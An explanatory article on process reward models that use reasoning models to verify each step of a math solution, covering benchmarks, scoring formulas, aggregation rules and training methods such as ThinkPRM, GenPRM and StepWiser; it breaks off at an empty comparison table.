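# Reasoning models as process reward models that check each step with a long chain of thought

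## Step labels, process reward models and how they are tested

A process reward model (PRM) is a model that scores each step of a solution to a problem, not only its final answer. Researchers use PRMs to choose among several solutions written by a language model, to guide a search through partial solutions, and to supply rewards for further training of a language model. Until recently, most PRMs returned only a number for each step. Since late 2024, several research groups have instead used reasoning models, which write out a check of each step, often at length, before they label it. This takes more computation, and most of the evidence so far on whether it produces better labels comes from mathematics.

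A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Any intermediate working it writes before giving an answer is its chain of thought. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write long chains of thought, in which it tries an approach, checks it and sometimes abandons it. OpenAI's o1-mini and DeepSeek-R1 are early examples. Each token takes computation, so a model that writes more also computes more before it answers. This computation is called test-time compute and is separate from the computation used in training. In this field, the generator writes the solution, and the judge labels or scores its steps.

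### A right answer with a wrong step in it

Suppose a box holds 16 red pencils and 48 blue ones, and the problem asks what fraction of the pencils is red. A generator answers in four steps:

1. The box holds 16 + 48 = 64 pencils.
2. The red pencils make up 16/64 of the total.
3. Cancel the digit 6 above and below the line, which leaves 1/4.
4. One quarter of the pencils are red.

The final answer is right and step 3 is nonsense. The same trick would turn 26/64 into 2/4.

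An outcome reward model gives the whole solution a single score. Developers usually train it by comparing final answers with known ones, and by that standard the pencil solution is correct. A PRM scores each of the four steps, and a good PRM gives the third a low score. Steps are defined partly by formatting, and in most datasets a step is a line or a paragraph.

On hard problems, solutions often reach the right final answer despite a wrong step, so the answer alone is weak evidence that the reasoning is sound. For *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had mathematicians look for errors in solutions by open models. Among solutions with a right final answer, the share containing a wrong step was 3.5% for GSM8K (grade-school exercises), 18.8% for MATH (competition problems), and 32.2% and 51.8% for the olympiad-level sets OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH.

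The term "step label" has two meanings. A correctness label marks whether a step is valid, given the problem and the earlier steps, so step 3 above would be labeled incorrect. A value label gives the chance that the solution will succeed from that step on. Step 3 would get a high value, because anyone who continues from "1/4" will reach the right answer.

### Where the labels come from

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) describes the best-known set of human step labels, PRM800K, which was collected at OpenAI. It contains 800,000 labels for steps in 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. Labellers marked each step, up to the first wrong one, as positive, negative or neutral. Neutral steps were subtly misleading, or valid but a poor idea. In choosing solutions to show the labellers, the team favoured those that had a wrong final answer but were rated highly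 by its best PRM at the time, because the PRM had to be mistaken about at least one step in each. All the solutions came from one generator, built on GPT-4.

Labelling steps by hand is expensive, and more so for harder mathematics, which fewer people can check. *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) labels steps without human labellers. A model finishes the solution several times from a given step, and the step's value label is based on how often the model reaches the known answer. Many later training sets use the same method. It requires problems with a known answer, and it would accept the pencil solution.

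### Classifier PRMs and reasoning PRMs

PRMs also differ in what they do before they give a score. A classifier PRM reads the problem and the steps so far and puts out a number. A reasoning PRM first writes a verification chain, a text in which it works through the step, and only then gives its verdict. (The literature mostly calls the former discriminative and the latter generative.) Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Process Reward Models*, put the difference into two formulas. With x for the problem and s for the steps up to the one in question, the score r of a classifier PRM is

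r = f(x, s)

whereas a reasoning PRM draws a verification chain z at random from the many it could write for that x and s, and then computes

r = h(x, s, z).

The extra z lets a reasoning PRM use more compute on the same step. The function f does a fixed amount of computation. Lightman and colleagues obtained all the step scores for a solution from one pass over the text, and a second pass would only have reproduced them. For the same reason, *Scaling Evaluation-Time Compute with Reasoning Models as Evaluators* (2025) leaves classifier PRMs out of its voting experiments. Getting more computation from a classifier PRM requires building a bigger one or training several. A reasoning PRM can generate a second chain that differs from the first and may reach a different verdict, so its user can sample several chains and combine their verdicts (parallel scaling). The user can also allow or force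 a single chain to run longer (sequential scaling).

Zheng and colleagues print an example of a judge's chain of thought. The generator had to find a whole number n between 0 and 180 for which cos n° = cos 568°, and its third step used the identity cos θ = cos(180° − θ). The judge, Alibaba's reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview, flagged the identity as doubtful, listed a few related ones, and then tested it at θ = 30°, where it fails because cos 150° is −√3/2 but cos 30° is √3/2. The judge marked the third step as the first error, which matches the human label. A classifier PRM might also have given the step a low score, but without explaining why.

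The two kinds of PRM differ in whether they write out their reasoning, not in whether the verdict is a number or a word. The PRM of Lightman and colleagues outputs its prediction as a single token, but it is still a classifier PRM. *ScalePRM* (2025) includes both a model that outputs only "correct" or "incorrect" for each step and one that writes a rationale before each verdict.

### Two benchmarks for judges

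ProcessBench has been the standard test of step-level judging in mathematics since December 2024. It contains 3,400 solutions by twelve open models of the Qwen and Llama families, with 400 to GSM8K problems and 1,000 to problems from each of the other three sets. The judge must name the first wrong step or report that there is none. For the pencil solution, the right response is step 3, and step 4 has no label. Zheng and colleagues don't label steps after the first error because correctness becomes hard to define. For example, if a solution gets x = 2 where x should be 3, the algebra that follows may be valid but use the wrong value.

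Annotators with doctoral-level training in mathematics labelled the solutions in ProcessBench, with reference solutions to consult. Three annotators had to agree on the same step. If the first three did not, the organisers brought in a fourth and a fifth, and they discarded the solution if there were still not three who agreed. They discarded about 30% of solutions for this reason. Zheng and colleagues concede that these may include the hardest problems. ProcessBench scores therefore cover only solutions on which experts could agree, which are probably easier to judge.

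By late 2025, the models that generated ProcessBench's solutions were weak by current standards, and few of its problems required a proof. Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) at Salesforce built a harder test, *Hard2Verify*. They gave 80 problems from recent olympiads to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, then among the strongest models available. After filtering, they kept 200 solutions with 1,860 steps in total. Human experts spent more than 500 hours labelling every step and found 780 wrong.

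| | ProcessBench | Hard2Verify |
|---|---|---|
| Problems | Grade school to olympiad, from four existing sets | 80 olympiad problems from 2024 on |
| Generators | 12 open models | GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 |
| Size | 3,400 solutions | 200 solutions, 1,860 steps |
| Share of open-ended problems | 10.3% | 78.5% |
| Labels | Position of the first wrong step, if any | Right or wrong for every step |
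| A step that rests on an earlier error | No label | Wrong |
| A true step without sufficient justification | Wrong only if the gap affects validity | Wrong |

Open-ended problems, most of them proofs, have no short answer that a judge could have memorised or could work out and compare. A judge on Hard2Verify has three tasks: label every step, decide whether the whole solution is free of errors, and identify the first error, as on ProcessBench. Pandit and colleagues count a step as wrong if it builds on an earlier error, even if the step is otherwise sound and exam markers would often give credit for it. Steps 3 and 4 of the pencil solution therefore both fail.

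The difference in the last row of the table can change scores. The judge in *LeanPRM* (2026) was trained on labels that mark the first step without a justification. If that step is true, the judge should therefore flag an earlier step than the one ProcessBench labels, which ProcessBench counts as a miss. Flags ahead of the labelled step increased from 158 to 236 to 379 over three successive training checkpoints. This is consistent with the judge losing points because of a different labelling convention rather than poor mathematics, but it doesn't establish that, because only the last two checkpoints shared their training data and the early flags haven't been audited.

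### Balanced F1

A judge can go wrong in two directions. It can label a correct step wrong, which is a false alarm, or label a wrong step correct, which is a missed error. Plain accuracy hides the difference, because a judge that approves of everything does well wherever most of the material is sound. Both benchmarks therefore measure accuracy on faulty items (a) and on sound items (b) separately and combine the two by their harmonic mean:

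balanced F1 = 2ab / (a + b)

A judge that is right on 90% of faulty solutions and 60% of sound ones scores 2 × 90 × 60 / 150 = 72, a little below the ordinary average of 75. The gap widens as the two accuracies move apart. A judge that never finds an error is right on 0% of faulty solutions and 100% of sound ones, so it scores 0, where the ordinary average would be 50. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) reports a classifier PRM that came close to this. It was trained on the public Math-Shepherd labels, and on the Omni-MATH part of ProcessBench it was right on 95.0% of the sound solutions and 4.0% of the faulty ones, for a score of 7.7.

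Zheng and colleagues call the measure defined above F1, although in machine learning F1 usually means the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Some later papers, including *Scaling Evaluation-Time Compute with Reasoning Models as Evaluators*, mistakenly describe the ProcessBench score this way. Pandit and colleagues use the ProcessBench formula but call it "balanced F1" to distinguish it from ordinary F1. The two scores can differ widely. Omni-MATH contributes 759 faulty solutions and 241 sound ones to ProcessBench. If flagging any step in a faulty solution counted as correct, a judge that called all of these solutions faulty would have a precision of 76%, a recall of 100% and an ordinary F1 of 86, but its balanced F1 would be 0 because it would misjudge every sound solution.

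ProcessBench scores each solution as a whole, and a judge gets credit for a faulty solution only if it names the exact step where the first error occurs. When Hard2Verify asks for a label on every step, it scores each step separately. Guessing those labels at random scores about 50, but would score much lower on the first-error task, where the judge must name the exact step or, if the solution is sound, accept every step. Scores on the two tasks are therefore not directly comparable. The headline figure for ProcessBench is usually the plain average of the scores on its four parts, so the 400 easy GSM8K solutions count as much as each set of 1,000 harder ones.

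### Best-of-N

Before these benchmarks existed, researchers mostly tested a PRM by its usefulness. In best-of-N, the generator writes N solutions to a problem, the judge scores them all, and the highest-scoring one becomes the answer. This takes one score per solution, so the step scores have to be combined. Lightman and colleagues multiplied them, while Wang and colleagues took the lowest. If the steps of the pencil solution got 0.99, 0.98, 0.05 and 0.90, the product would be about 0.04 and the minimum 0.05, so the solution would score low under either rule. The PRM that Lightman and colleagues trained on PRM800K picked solutions with the right final answer on 78.2% of a held-out set of MATH problems. It did better than an outcome reward model and majority voting, which takes the most frequent answer without a judge.

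But best-of-N scores only final answers, so a judge isn't penalized for accepting the pencil solution. Zhang and colleagues trained classifier PRMs on labels from different sources and ran both tests. In best-of-8, averaged over seven benchmarks, the PRM trained on their own completion-based labels reached 65.9% and the one trained on human labels reached 64.9%. Majority voting beat both, at 66.2%. On ProcessBench, the PRM trained on human labels scored 56.5 and the other 40.1, although the latter had more than three times as many training samples. The sources differed in their problems and solutions as well as in who labelled them, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the labels. But it does suggest that a good best-of-N result is weak evidence that a judge can find the step where a solution goes wrong.

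## How a written verification becomes a score for each step

A reasoning PRM produces text, but best-of-N and search need numbers. Developers therefore have the judge end its verification chain with one of two fixed tokens, and they compute a score from the probabilities it assigns to the two tokens. Kim, Wu and colleagues (2025) describe a simple version in *Scaling Evaluation-time Compute with Reasoning Models as Process Evaluators*. They give an off-the-shelf reasoning model the problem, the earlier steps and the step under review, and prompt it to output 1 if the step is correct and 0 if it isn't. They instruct the judge, "Don't try to solve the problem", and tell it to ignore whether the step is useful or likely to lead to the right answer, so thelab​el measures correctness rather than value.

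At every point in a text, a language model gives each token in its vocabulary a raw score, called a logit, and converts these logits into probabilities. At the point where the verdict comes, only two of them matter: ℓ₁ for the token "1" and ℓ₀ for the token "0". Kim and colleagues turn the pair into a score between 0 and 1 with a function called the softmax:

r = exp(ℓ₁) / (exp(ℓ₀) + exp(ℓ₁))

Logits of 6 and 4 give r = 0.88, and so do logits of 3 and 1, because r depends only on the difference between the two logits. Equal logits give r = 0.5. The chain of thought affects the score only through these two logits.

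A solution must be divided into steps before the judge can label them. Line breaks often suffice, but Kim and colleagues had a second language model insert the divisions because some solutions, especially programs, have no useful line breaks. Bad divisions cause false alarms. The team examined 90 solutions with correct final answers in which a judge had flagged a step, and in 12 of them the problem was how the text was divided or laid out. In one, two separate equations had run together on a line and looked like one false equation.

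### One chain for all steps, or one call per step

A judge can check a whole solution in one chain, with a verdict after each step. Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reward Models That Think*, print an example by ThinkPRM-14B, a reasoning model that they trained as a judge. The problem removes a 1 × 1 × 1 cube from the corner of a 4 × 2 × 2 block and asks for the surface area of what is left. The solution has four steps:

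1. The surface area of the original block is 40.
2. The cut removes three unit squares of surface and adds three.
3. The net change is zero.
4. The new surface area is 40.

The judge puts the dimensions into the formula for step 1, gets 2(8 + 8 + 4) = 40, and labels the step correct. At step 2, it works out that removing the small cube from its corner takes away three outer faces and exposes three new ones. It then turns to another approach, returns to the first, and labels the step correct. Steps 3 and 4 follow from step 2, so they take only a sentence or two each. After the last verdict, the judge notes that some cuts do change the surface area, but it concludes that the solution is correct. Each of the four verdicts has its own pair of logits, so a single chain can supply four scores.

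Kim and colleagues prefer a separate call for each step. In the call for step 3 of this solution, the judge would receive the problem and steps 1 to 3, but not what it had written about steps 1 and 2. It would write a chain about step 3 alone and give one verdict. If the task is to find the first error, the answer is the earliest step with a 0.

Judging each step in a separate call can take more compute than judging the whole solution in one call. Kim and colleagues approximate the compute for a call as the number of parameters in the model (the numbers it learned in training) times the number of tokens it writes. In their illustration, a generator with 70 billion parameters writes a solution of 1,000 tokens, and a judge with 7 billion parameters writes 3,000 tokens about the whole solution. Judging then takes 30% as much compute as generating. If the judge wrote 3,000 tokens about each of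 ten steps, judging would take three times as much compute as generating. That is probably an overestimate, since a chain about one step can be shorter than a chain about all of them. Separate calls also repeat the input. For ten steps of equal length, the judge reads 55 steps' worth of text instead of ten, although software can reuse some of the work on the parts that the calls share. However, the separate calls can all run at the same time, because none depends on another's verdict.

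Checking all the steps in a single chain takes less compute than checking each step in a separate call, and the judge can reuse calculations from earlier steps. It can also stop early. The prompt that Khalifa and colleagues used to create training chains has the judge stop at the first wrong step. But the problem, the solution and the whole verification must fit into the model's context window, the amount of text it can handle at once, and developers often set a lower limit to save compute. Khalifa and colleagues allow ThinkPRM 8,192 tokens, which is ample for four steps but would leave only about 150 per step for a solution of 53 steps, the longest in their training data. Kim and colleagues give two reasons for separate calls. A single chain may not fit into the context window, and a judge with only one step to check has to examine it more thoroughly. In their tests, separate calls found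 errors more accurately.

*GenPRM* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses an intermediate layout. Its judge verifies one step at a time but keeps its chains about earlier steps in the context. The judge can build on earlier checks, as in a single chain, but the input grows with every chain and the steps can't be verified in parallel.

### From step scores to one score for the solution

To get the single score that best-of-N needs, Kim and colleagues average the logits of the step scores instead of taking the minimum. The logit of a score r is log(r / (1 − r)), the logarithm of the odds that the step is correct. For a score from the softmax formula, this equals ℓ₁ − ℓ₀, the gap between the judge's two raw scores. The rule averages the logits of all n steps and converts the result back into a number between 0 and 1:

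r(solution) = σ( (1/n) × Σ log(rₖ / (1 − rₖ)) ), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−t))

Kim and colleagues print this formula without the logarithm, which is almost certainly a misprint. The paper they cite for the rule, *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2024), includes the logarithm and lists the average of the plain odds as a separate rule with a different name. The printed version would work poorly because odds are never negative, so σ would never give a score below 0.5. A solution with a score of 0.05 on every step would still get 0.51.

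The step scores of the pencil solution convert as follows:

| Step | Score | Odds | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 99 | 4.60 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 49 | 3.89 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.053 | −2.94 |
| 4 | 0.90 | 9 | 2.20 |

The minimum is 0.05. The average logit is 1.94, which converts to 0.87. Suppose a rival solution has no wrong step but the judge is less sure of it and gives all four steps 0.80. Both rules then give the rival 0.80. The minimum picks the rival, while the average of the logits picks the pencil solution, because three confident approvals outweigh one rejection. (Without the logarithm, the pencil solution would score almost exactly 1.)

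A likely reason to average step scores is that judges raise false alarms. Among the 90 flagged steps that Kim and colleagues examined, 40 contained a real error. Of the other 50, 12 had bad divisions, 17 merely restated the problem or announced a plan, and 21 were correct reasoning. When the lowest step score becomes the solution's score, one false alarm is enough to give a sound solution a low score, and a long solution has more steps at which this can happen. Averaging reduces the effect of a false alarm, but it reduces the effect of a real error just as much.

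Which rule works better seems to depend on the judge. Kim and colleagues report that averaging the logits worked better than taking the minimum for their reasoning judges, but their published comparison covers only classifier PRMs, for which averaging worked worse. With the classifier Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, best-of-8 accuracy was 48.2% under the minimum and 43.8% under the average. Sun and colleagues, who also used classifier PRMs, found that the minimum generally did well in best-of-N, while the product did well in weighted voting, in which each final answer collects the scores of all the solutions that reach it. They also found that using only the last step's score worked much better for PRMs trained on Math-Shepherd's labels than for those trained on PRM800K's human labels. This fits the difference between the labels, since Math-Shepherd's value label on the last step already estimates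 whether the whole solution succeeds.

It is also possible to skip the step scores. When ThinkPRM has finished its chain, the software adds the question "Is the solution correct?" and compares the probabilities of the two possible answers:

r(solution) = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

This is the softmax formula again, with different tokens. Kim and colleagues combine both approaches. They run the judge once on the whole solution and once on each step, and take a weighted average of the two results:

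r(final) = α × r(whole) + (1 − α) × r(steps)

In their main experiments α is 0.5, so the two count equally.

### Running code before the verdict

A judge that checks arithmetic in prose can make arithmetic mistakes of its own. Zhao and colleagues therefore let their judge, GenPRM, write a short program as part of its verification. The judge first analyses the step in words and then writes code to test it. Software runs the code and inserts the output into the text, and the judge continues from there to its verdict. With x for the problem, s for the steps, z for the verification chains (now including code) and o for the outputs, the score of step k is

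rₖ = P(Yes | x, s₁…sₖ, z₁…zₖ, o₁…oₖ)

This is the probability that the next token is "Yes", given everything to the right of the bar. Zhao and colleagues don't divide by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No", but dividing would barely change the result if the judge gives almost no probability to any other token. With the outputs removed, the formula describes an ordinary reasoning PRM in their layout, and with the chains removed too, a classifier PRM that answers in one word.

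Code checks only what it is written to test. For step 3 of the pencil solution, a program that compares 16/64 with 1/4 would find them equal and seem to confirm the step. A program that applies the same cancellation to 26/64 would expose the error, because 26/64 is about 0.41 and 2/4 is 0.5. The judge has to identify the method, rather than the result, as the doubtful part before it writes the code.

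Running code helped GenPRM only a little. With eight chains per step, the 7-billion-parameter version averaged 79.3 on ProcessBench when it wrote only the analysis, 79.9 when it also wrote code that wasn't run, and 80.5 when the code was run. So about half of the gain came from writing the code without running it. Running the code mattered more for a version trained to write only code, without analysis in words, which scored 64.2 without running it and 69.6 with it. All of these figures come from mathematics problems, where a few lines of code can test many steps. A proof step about all numbers is harder to settle by running a program on some of them.

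The code's output can also contradict the written analysis. Zhao and colleagues saw this while generating training data with the reasoning model QwQ-32B. The model then kept reasoning until the two agreed. Agreement doesn't guarantee a correct verdict, because the mistake may be in the code.

### When a reasoning model is only prompted

The scoring formulas assume that the chain ends in a verdict. Khalifa and colleagues tested several off-the-shelf reasoning models as judges on the two hardest parts of ProcessBench, and their software could not extract a verdict from a substantial number of chains. Some chains gave the verdict in the wrong format. In others, the judge reached the token limit before giving a verdict, or repeated itself until it did.

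One of the printed failures comes from QwQ-32B-Preview. The problem defines f(x) = (3x − 2)/(x − 2) and asks for f(−2) + f(−1) + f(0). The judge lists the steps of the solution, then misstates the function as "numerator" over "denominator". It objects to its own misstatement, repeats it, and continues in this loop.

DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B failed differently on a solution about the continued fraction 1 + 1/(1 + 2/(1 + 1/(1 + 2/…))). It found a mistake in step 6 and concluded that the solution was flawed from there on. That was enough for a verdict, but it went on to calculate the value itself. Its algebra correctly gave √2, about 1.414, but its numerical check gave about 2.414, the value of the denominator 1 + 2/(1 + 1/(…)) rather than the whole expression. The judge couldn't reconcile the two numbers and kept redefining its variables. Khalifa and colleagues suggest that judges start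 solving problems because of how they were trained. That seems plausible, since reasoning models spend much of their training solving problems.

Failures of this kind show up in the lengths of the chains. When Khalifa and colleagues prompted the same 14-billion-parameter model, most of its accurate chains were under 3,000 tokens. The lengths of the inaccurate chains were spread more evenly, with a sharp peak between 7,000 and 8,000 tokens. Length needn't be the cause, since harder problems may lead to both longer chains and more mistakes.

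Changing a few words in the prompt also moved the F1 score by up to 3 to 4 points in some cases. A difference of that size between two prompted judges could therefore come from the wording of their prompts rather than from the models.

A readable verdict can still misrepresent the chain of thought before it. In another printed example, the 14-billion-parameter model checks a geometry solution and flags one claim as possibly misstated, an argument from symmetry as "hand-wavy", and a conclusion that two angles are 45° as insufficiently justified. Its final verdict is yes, "but with some reservations". Khalifa and colleagues count this verification as wrong. The score depends on the probability of "yes" at the end, and the formula doesn't ensure that the reservations lower it.

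The ThinkPRM software prompts the judge for a verdict after its chain of thought, which guarantees a number even if the judge was still looping at the token limit. But that number may be based on an unfinished check. Fine-tuning on examples of good verifications makes most of these failures less common.

### Faults that remain after training

Even trained judges tend to give scores close to 0 or 1. Khalifa and colleagues attribute this partly to reading the score from tokens such as "yes" and "no", whose probabilities are usually very high or very low. Scores also become more extreme because the chain has usually stated the conclusion before the verdict, which only repeats it. A score of 0.99 may therefore mean little more than that the verdict matches the chain, and it shouldn't be read as a 99% chance that the step is valid.

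Extreme scores do little harm if the judge only has to sort steps into right and wrong, but they make it hard to rank solutions. Kim and colleagues found that their judge gave almost the same whole-solution score to all the solutions it considered correct. In one experiment, they kept only the solutions that scored above 0.99 and ranked them by their step scores. This picked right answers more often than using the whole-solution scores alone. Averaging the scores from several chains also produces values between the extremes whenever the chains disagree.

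Khalifa and colleagues call the other fault step label interference. Once ThinkPRM has labelled a step incorrect, it becomes more likely to label the following steps incorrect too. They observed this but give no figure for the size of the effect. Hard2Verify counts a step that builds on an error as wrong, so under its rules many of these later labels would be right. But if the original label was a false alarm, ThinkPRM may go on to reject a series of sound steps. That would weaken the case for averaging logits, which helps only if false alarms are isolated.

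Interference between steps should be weaker when each step is judged in a separate call, because the judge's context doesn't include its earlier verdicts. The context still includes the earlier steps, and an error in one of them may make the judge more likely to mark the next one wrong. GenPRM is more prone to interference because its earlier verification chains stay in the context.

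## Training a reasoning model to verify steps

There are few good verifications to train a judge on. PRM800K contains step labels but no explanations, and few people have written long verifications of someone else's solution. Developers therefore have a reasoning model write the verification chains and use step labels to choose which ones to train on.

### ThinkPRM: imitating a thousand verifications

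Khalifa and colleagues started from solutions in PRM800K, whose steps already had human labels. They had QwQ-32B-Preview write four chains for each solution and kept a chain if it met three conditions:

- Software could extract a verdict for each step.
- Every verdict matched the human label.
- The chain had at most 4,096 tokens.

They stopped at 1,000 chains, 486 for solutions that reach the right final answer and 514 for solutions that don't. The chains contain 8,099 step labels, of which 92.3% are "correct". One chain covers a seven-step solution for the area of a square with a perimeter of 32 feet, with a sentence or two of comment on each step before its verdict. The average chain has 1,037 tokens, far fewer than an untrained judge often writes.

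The team then used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce example texts. With x for the problem and its solution and y₁, y₂, … for the tokens of a chain, training reduces the loss

L = −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁)

The loss is low when the model gives a high probability to each next token in the example. All tokens count equally. An average chain has about 1,000 tokens and eight verdicts, so most of the text the model learns to reproduce is the reasoning around the verdicts.

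Fine-tuning on four workstation GPUs took half an hour for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and two hours for a 7-billion-parameter one. On a single A100, a data-centre GPU, it took 1.5 hours for the 14-billion-parameter model and 4.5 hours for QwQ-32B-Preview. These times exclude sampling the chains and the human labelling that OpenAI had already paid for.

Averaged over the two hardest parts of ProcessBench, the 14-billion-parameter model had an F1 score of 70.3 when prompted and 86.5 after fine-tuning. The model only had to say whether the whole solution was correct, so these scores aren't comparable with the usual ones for naming the first error. The share of chains without a readable verdict fell from about 16% to 2.3%. Part of the F1 gain was possible without training, since the untrained model scored 77.2 when Khalifa and colleagues changed the prompt to ask for the first wrong step before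 the yes or no. For QwQ-32B-Preview, the better prompt raised the score from 53.1 to 67.2, and fine-tuning brought it only to 73.2. Its share of unreadable verdicts on OlympiadBench rose from 7.9% to 15.1%. The team suspects that this model needed full training instead of LoRA, the method they used, which saves computing resources by training a small set of added parameters and leaving the original ones unchanged.

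The 14-billion-parameter student scored well above QwQ-32B-Preview, the larger model that wrote its training chains. With the prompt that produced those chains, which asks for a verdict on each step, QwQ-32B-Preview scored only 40.1 on OlympiadBench and 36.6 on Omni-MATH. The filter must account for much of the difference. A thousand short verifications, many of them of easy steps, probably taught the student to check steps in order, give a verdict on each and stop, and are unlikely to have taught it much mathematics.

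### Matching every step or only the final verdict

Requiring a match on every step throws away many chains. Khalifa and colleagues tested a looser filter that uses known final answers instead of step labels. It keeps a chain if the verdict on the last step is "correct" for a right answer or "incorrect" for a wrong one.

The looser filter lets in two kinds of bad example. A chain that approves all four steps of the pencil solution passes, because the final answer is right. A chain that rejects step 2 and everything after it also passes when the solution's first error is actually at step 5.

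From the same source, the strict filter yielded 65,000 chains and the looser one 128,000. The team fine-tuned the 1.5-billion-parameter model on each set and used the resulting judges in beam search, where a generator proposes several next steps and the judge's scores determine which partial solutions to continue. On a sample of 100 competition problems from MATH-500, the judge trained on the smaller set led to clearly more correct answers. This is good evidence that cleaner labels can help more than doubling the data, but it comes from one small model, and the test, like best-of-N, scored only final answers. A direct test of step labels would probably have shown a larger difference.

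More data helped when it passed the strict filter. The 1.5- and 14-billion-parameter versions trained on all 65,000 chains did better in best-of-N on MATH-500 than those trained on 1,000, but somewhat worse outside mathematics. Khalifa and colleagues attribute the worse results to the difference between the training data and the new tasks. They used the 1,000-chain versions for all their other results.

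### GenPRM: labels from two sources

Zhao and colleagues built GenPRM without human labels. They had a small general-purpose model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, write solutions to the 7,500 problems in the MATH training set, aiming for both right and wrong solutions to each. Very easy and very hard problems took up to 2,048 attempts, and they dropped any problem whose attempts were all right or all wrong.

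Each step then gets two labels. One comes from completions by a mathematics model, as in Math-Shepherd, and the step counts as good if the success rate stays at 80% or more of what it was before the step. The other comes from QwQ-32B, which checks each step in words and code and then names the first wrong step or reports that there is none. If the two labels disagree on any step, Zhao and colleagues discard the whole solution. This removed about 51% of the data and left 23,000 examples. (They describe these as 23,000 problems, but they began with 7,500, so the figure must refer to solutions.)

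The judge is trained on QwQ-32B's text with the same kind of supervised fine-tuning as ThinkPRM. It starts from versions of DeepSeek-R1-Distill with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters, which can already write long chains of thought. Labelling takes the most computation. For each step, the mathematics model finishes the solution 32 times on the easiest problems and 128 times on the hardest, so a hard problem with eight steps can take 1,024 completions before QwQ-32B starts writing. Half of the labelled solutions then go unused.

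Discarding disagreements tends to remove solutions that contain a wrong step but still reach the correct answer, which are the most useful ones for training a judge of correctness. In the pencil solution, for example, the completions would label step 3 good, QwQ-32B would probably label it wrong, and the solution would be dropped. The filter also removes valid steps from which the mathematics model happens to fail. The remaining labels are more reliable, but they come from cases where a step's validity matches whether the completions succeed.

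Agreement between the two labels is strong evidence only if their sources make different mistakes. Here, all the labeling models belong to Alibaba's Qwen family. Zhao and colleagues also list the known answer among the inputs to the stage where QwQ-32B writes its chains. If QwQ-32B saw that answer, both labels would depend on it, and a step that leads to the right answer for the wrong reason would be more likely to pass both checks. *ScalePRM* also does without known answers and trains its judges on about 63,000 verifications that a model either selected by voting or revised itself.

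### StepWiser: rewarding the judge's own chains

ThinkPRM and GenPRM learn from a fixed set of chains of thought written by another model. *STEPWISER* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) instead uses reinforcement learning, the method that also gives reasoning models their long chains of thought. The judge writes its own chains during training and receives a reward when its verdict is right. The starting models, Qwen2.5-Instruct with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, are ordinary language models rather than reasoning models.

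Xiong and colleagues first changed what counts as a step. Splitting a solution at blank lines often separates a phrase such as "for the second term, we have" from the equation that completes it, which leaves a judge little to check in either part. They wrote rules for dividing solutions into what they call chunks. Each chunk should serve one purpose and be logically continuous, and a new one should start when the solution enters a new phase, such as moving from solving an equation to checking the result. They had a larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, divide correct solutions by these rules, and kept only divisions that reproduced the original text exactly. They then fine-tuned the generator on these divided solutions so that it marks its own chunks as it writes.

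Solutions from the 7-billion-parameter generator now averaged 6.8 chunks, compared with 9.9 steps when split at blank lines, and its accuracy on MATH-500 stayed at 73.3%. For the smaller model, chunking cut the number of pieces to label from 5.5 million to 3.5 million. Chunking also improved the judge, but only when the judge was trained with reinforcement learning. Under one labelling rule, the small judge's ProcessBench score rose from 31.0 to 36.2, while a classifier PRM trained by supervised fine-tuning scored about 24 with or without chunking. Xiong and colleagues didn't test chunking on the output of reasoning models, where splitting at blank lines produces more than 150 pieces of about 30 tokens each.

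Each chunk's label is based on the success rate of 16 completions. Several rules for converting that rate into a positive or negative label were compared. The judge reads the problem, the earlier chunks and the new one, writes a chain of thought, and ends with "Positive" or "Negative". It gets a reward of 1 if its verdict matches the label and 0 if it doesn't.

The judge is prompted to check whether the chunk contains "any explicit errors", but the label measures success. On step 3 of the pencil solution, a chain that identified the false cancellation and answered "Negative" would get 0, and one that accepted the step would get 1. Training would then push the judge away from answering its prompt correctly. The harm would probably be greatest on olympiad problems, where solutions with the right answer often contain a wrong step.

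#### How the reward changes the judge

The training algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each chunk, the judge writes four chains, and GRPO compares their rewards with one another. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, give the calculation for a chain with reward r:

A = (r − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

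If three of the four chains reach the right verdict, the rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0, with a mean of 0.75 and a standard deviation of 0.43. Each right chain gets A = 0.58 and the wrong one gets −1.73. Training then makes every token in the right chains a little more likely and those in the wrong chain less likely, in proportion to A. If only one chain had been right, its A would have been 1.73. The judge therefore learns most from rare successes on hard chunks and rare failures on easy ones.

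When all four verdicts agree, all the rewards are equal and the judge learns nothing from that chunk. The 7-billion-parameter judge's chains quickly became so alike that it gave the same verdict four times, and it stopped improving after about 200 training steps. GRPO limits how far one update can change the probability of a token. Xiong and colleagues raised only the limit on increases, which gives unlikely wordings more chance to become common. This kept the chains varied for longer.

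The same property explains why the two classes need to be balanced. Under one of the labelling rules, 70.2% of the smaller model's chunks were positive, so a judge that approved everything would get an average reward of 0.70 without checking anything. It would also get four equal rewards on every faulty chunk, so GRPO could no longer correct it. Xiong and colleagues therefore dropped positive examples at random until the classes were equal. Without this step, the larger judge's ProcessBench score fell from 60.5 to 47.9, as it got better at accepting correct steps but much worse at finding errors. The labelling rule in that experiment had made only 56.5% of the smaller model's chunks positive, so even a small imbalance may do damage.

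Labelling the chunks for the larger model took about 14 days on eight A100 GPUs, and reinforcement learning took another five days. Together they used about 3,650 GPU-hours, compared with 1.5 GPU-hours for fine-tuning the 14-billion-parameter ThinkPRM on existing labels.

| | ThinkPRM | GenPRM | StepWiser |
|---|---|---|---|
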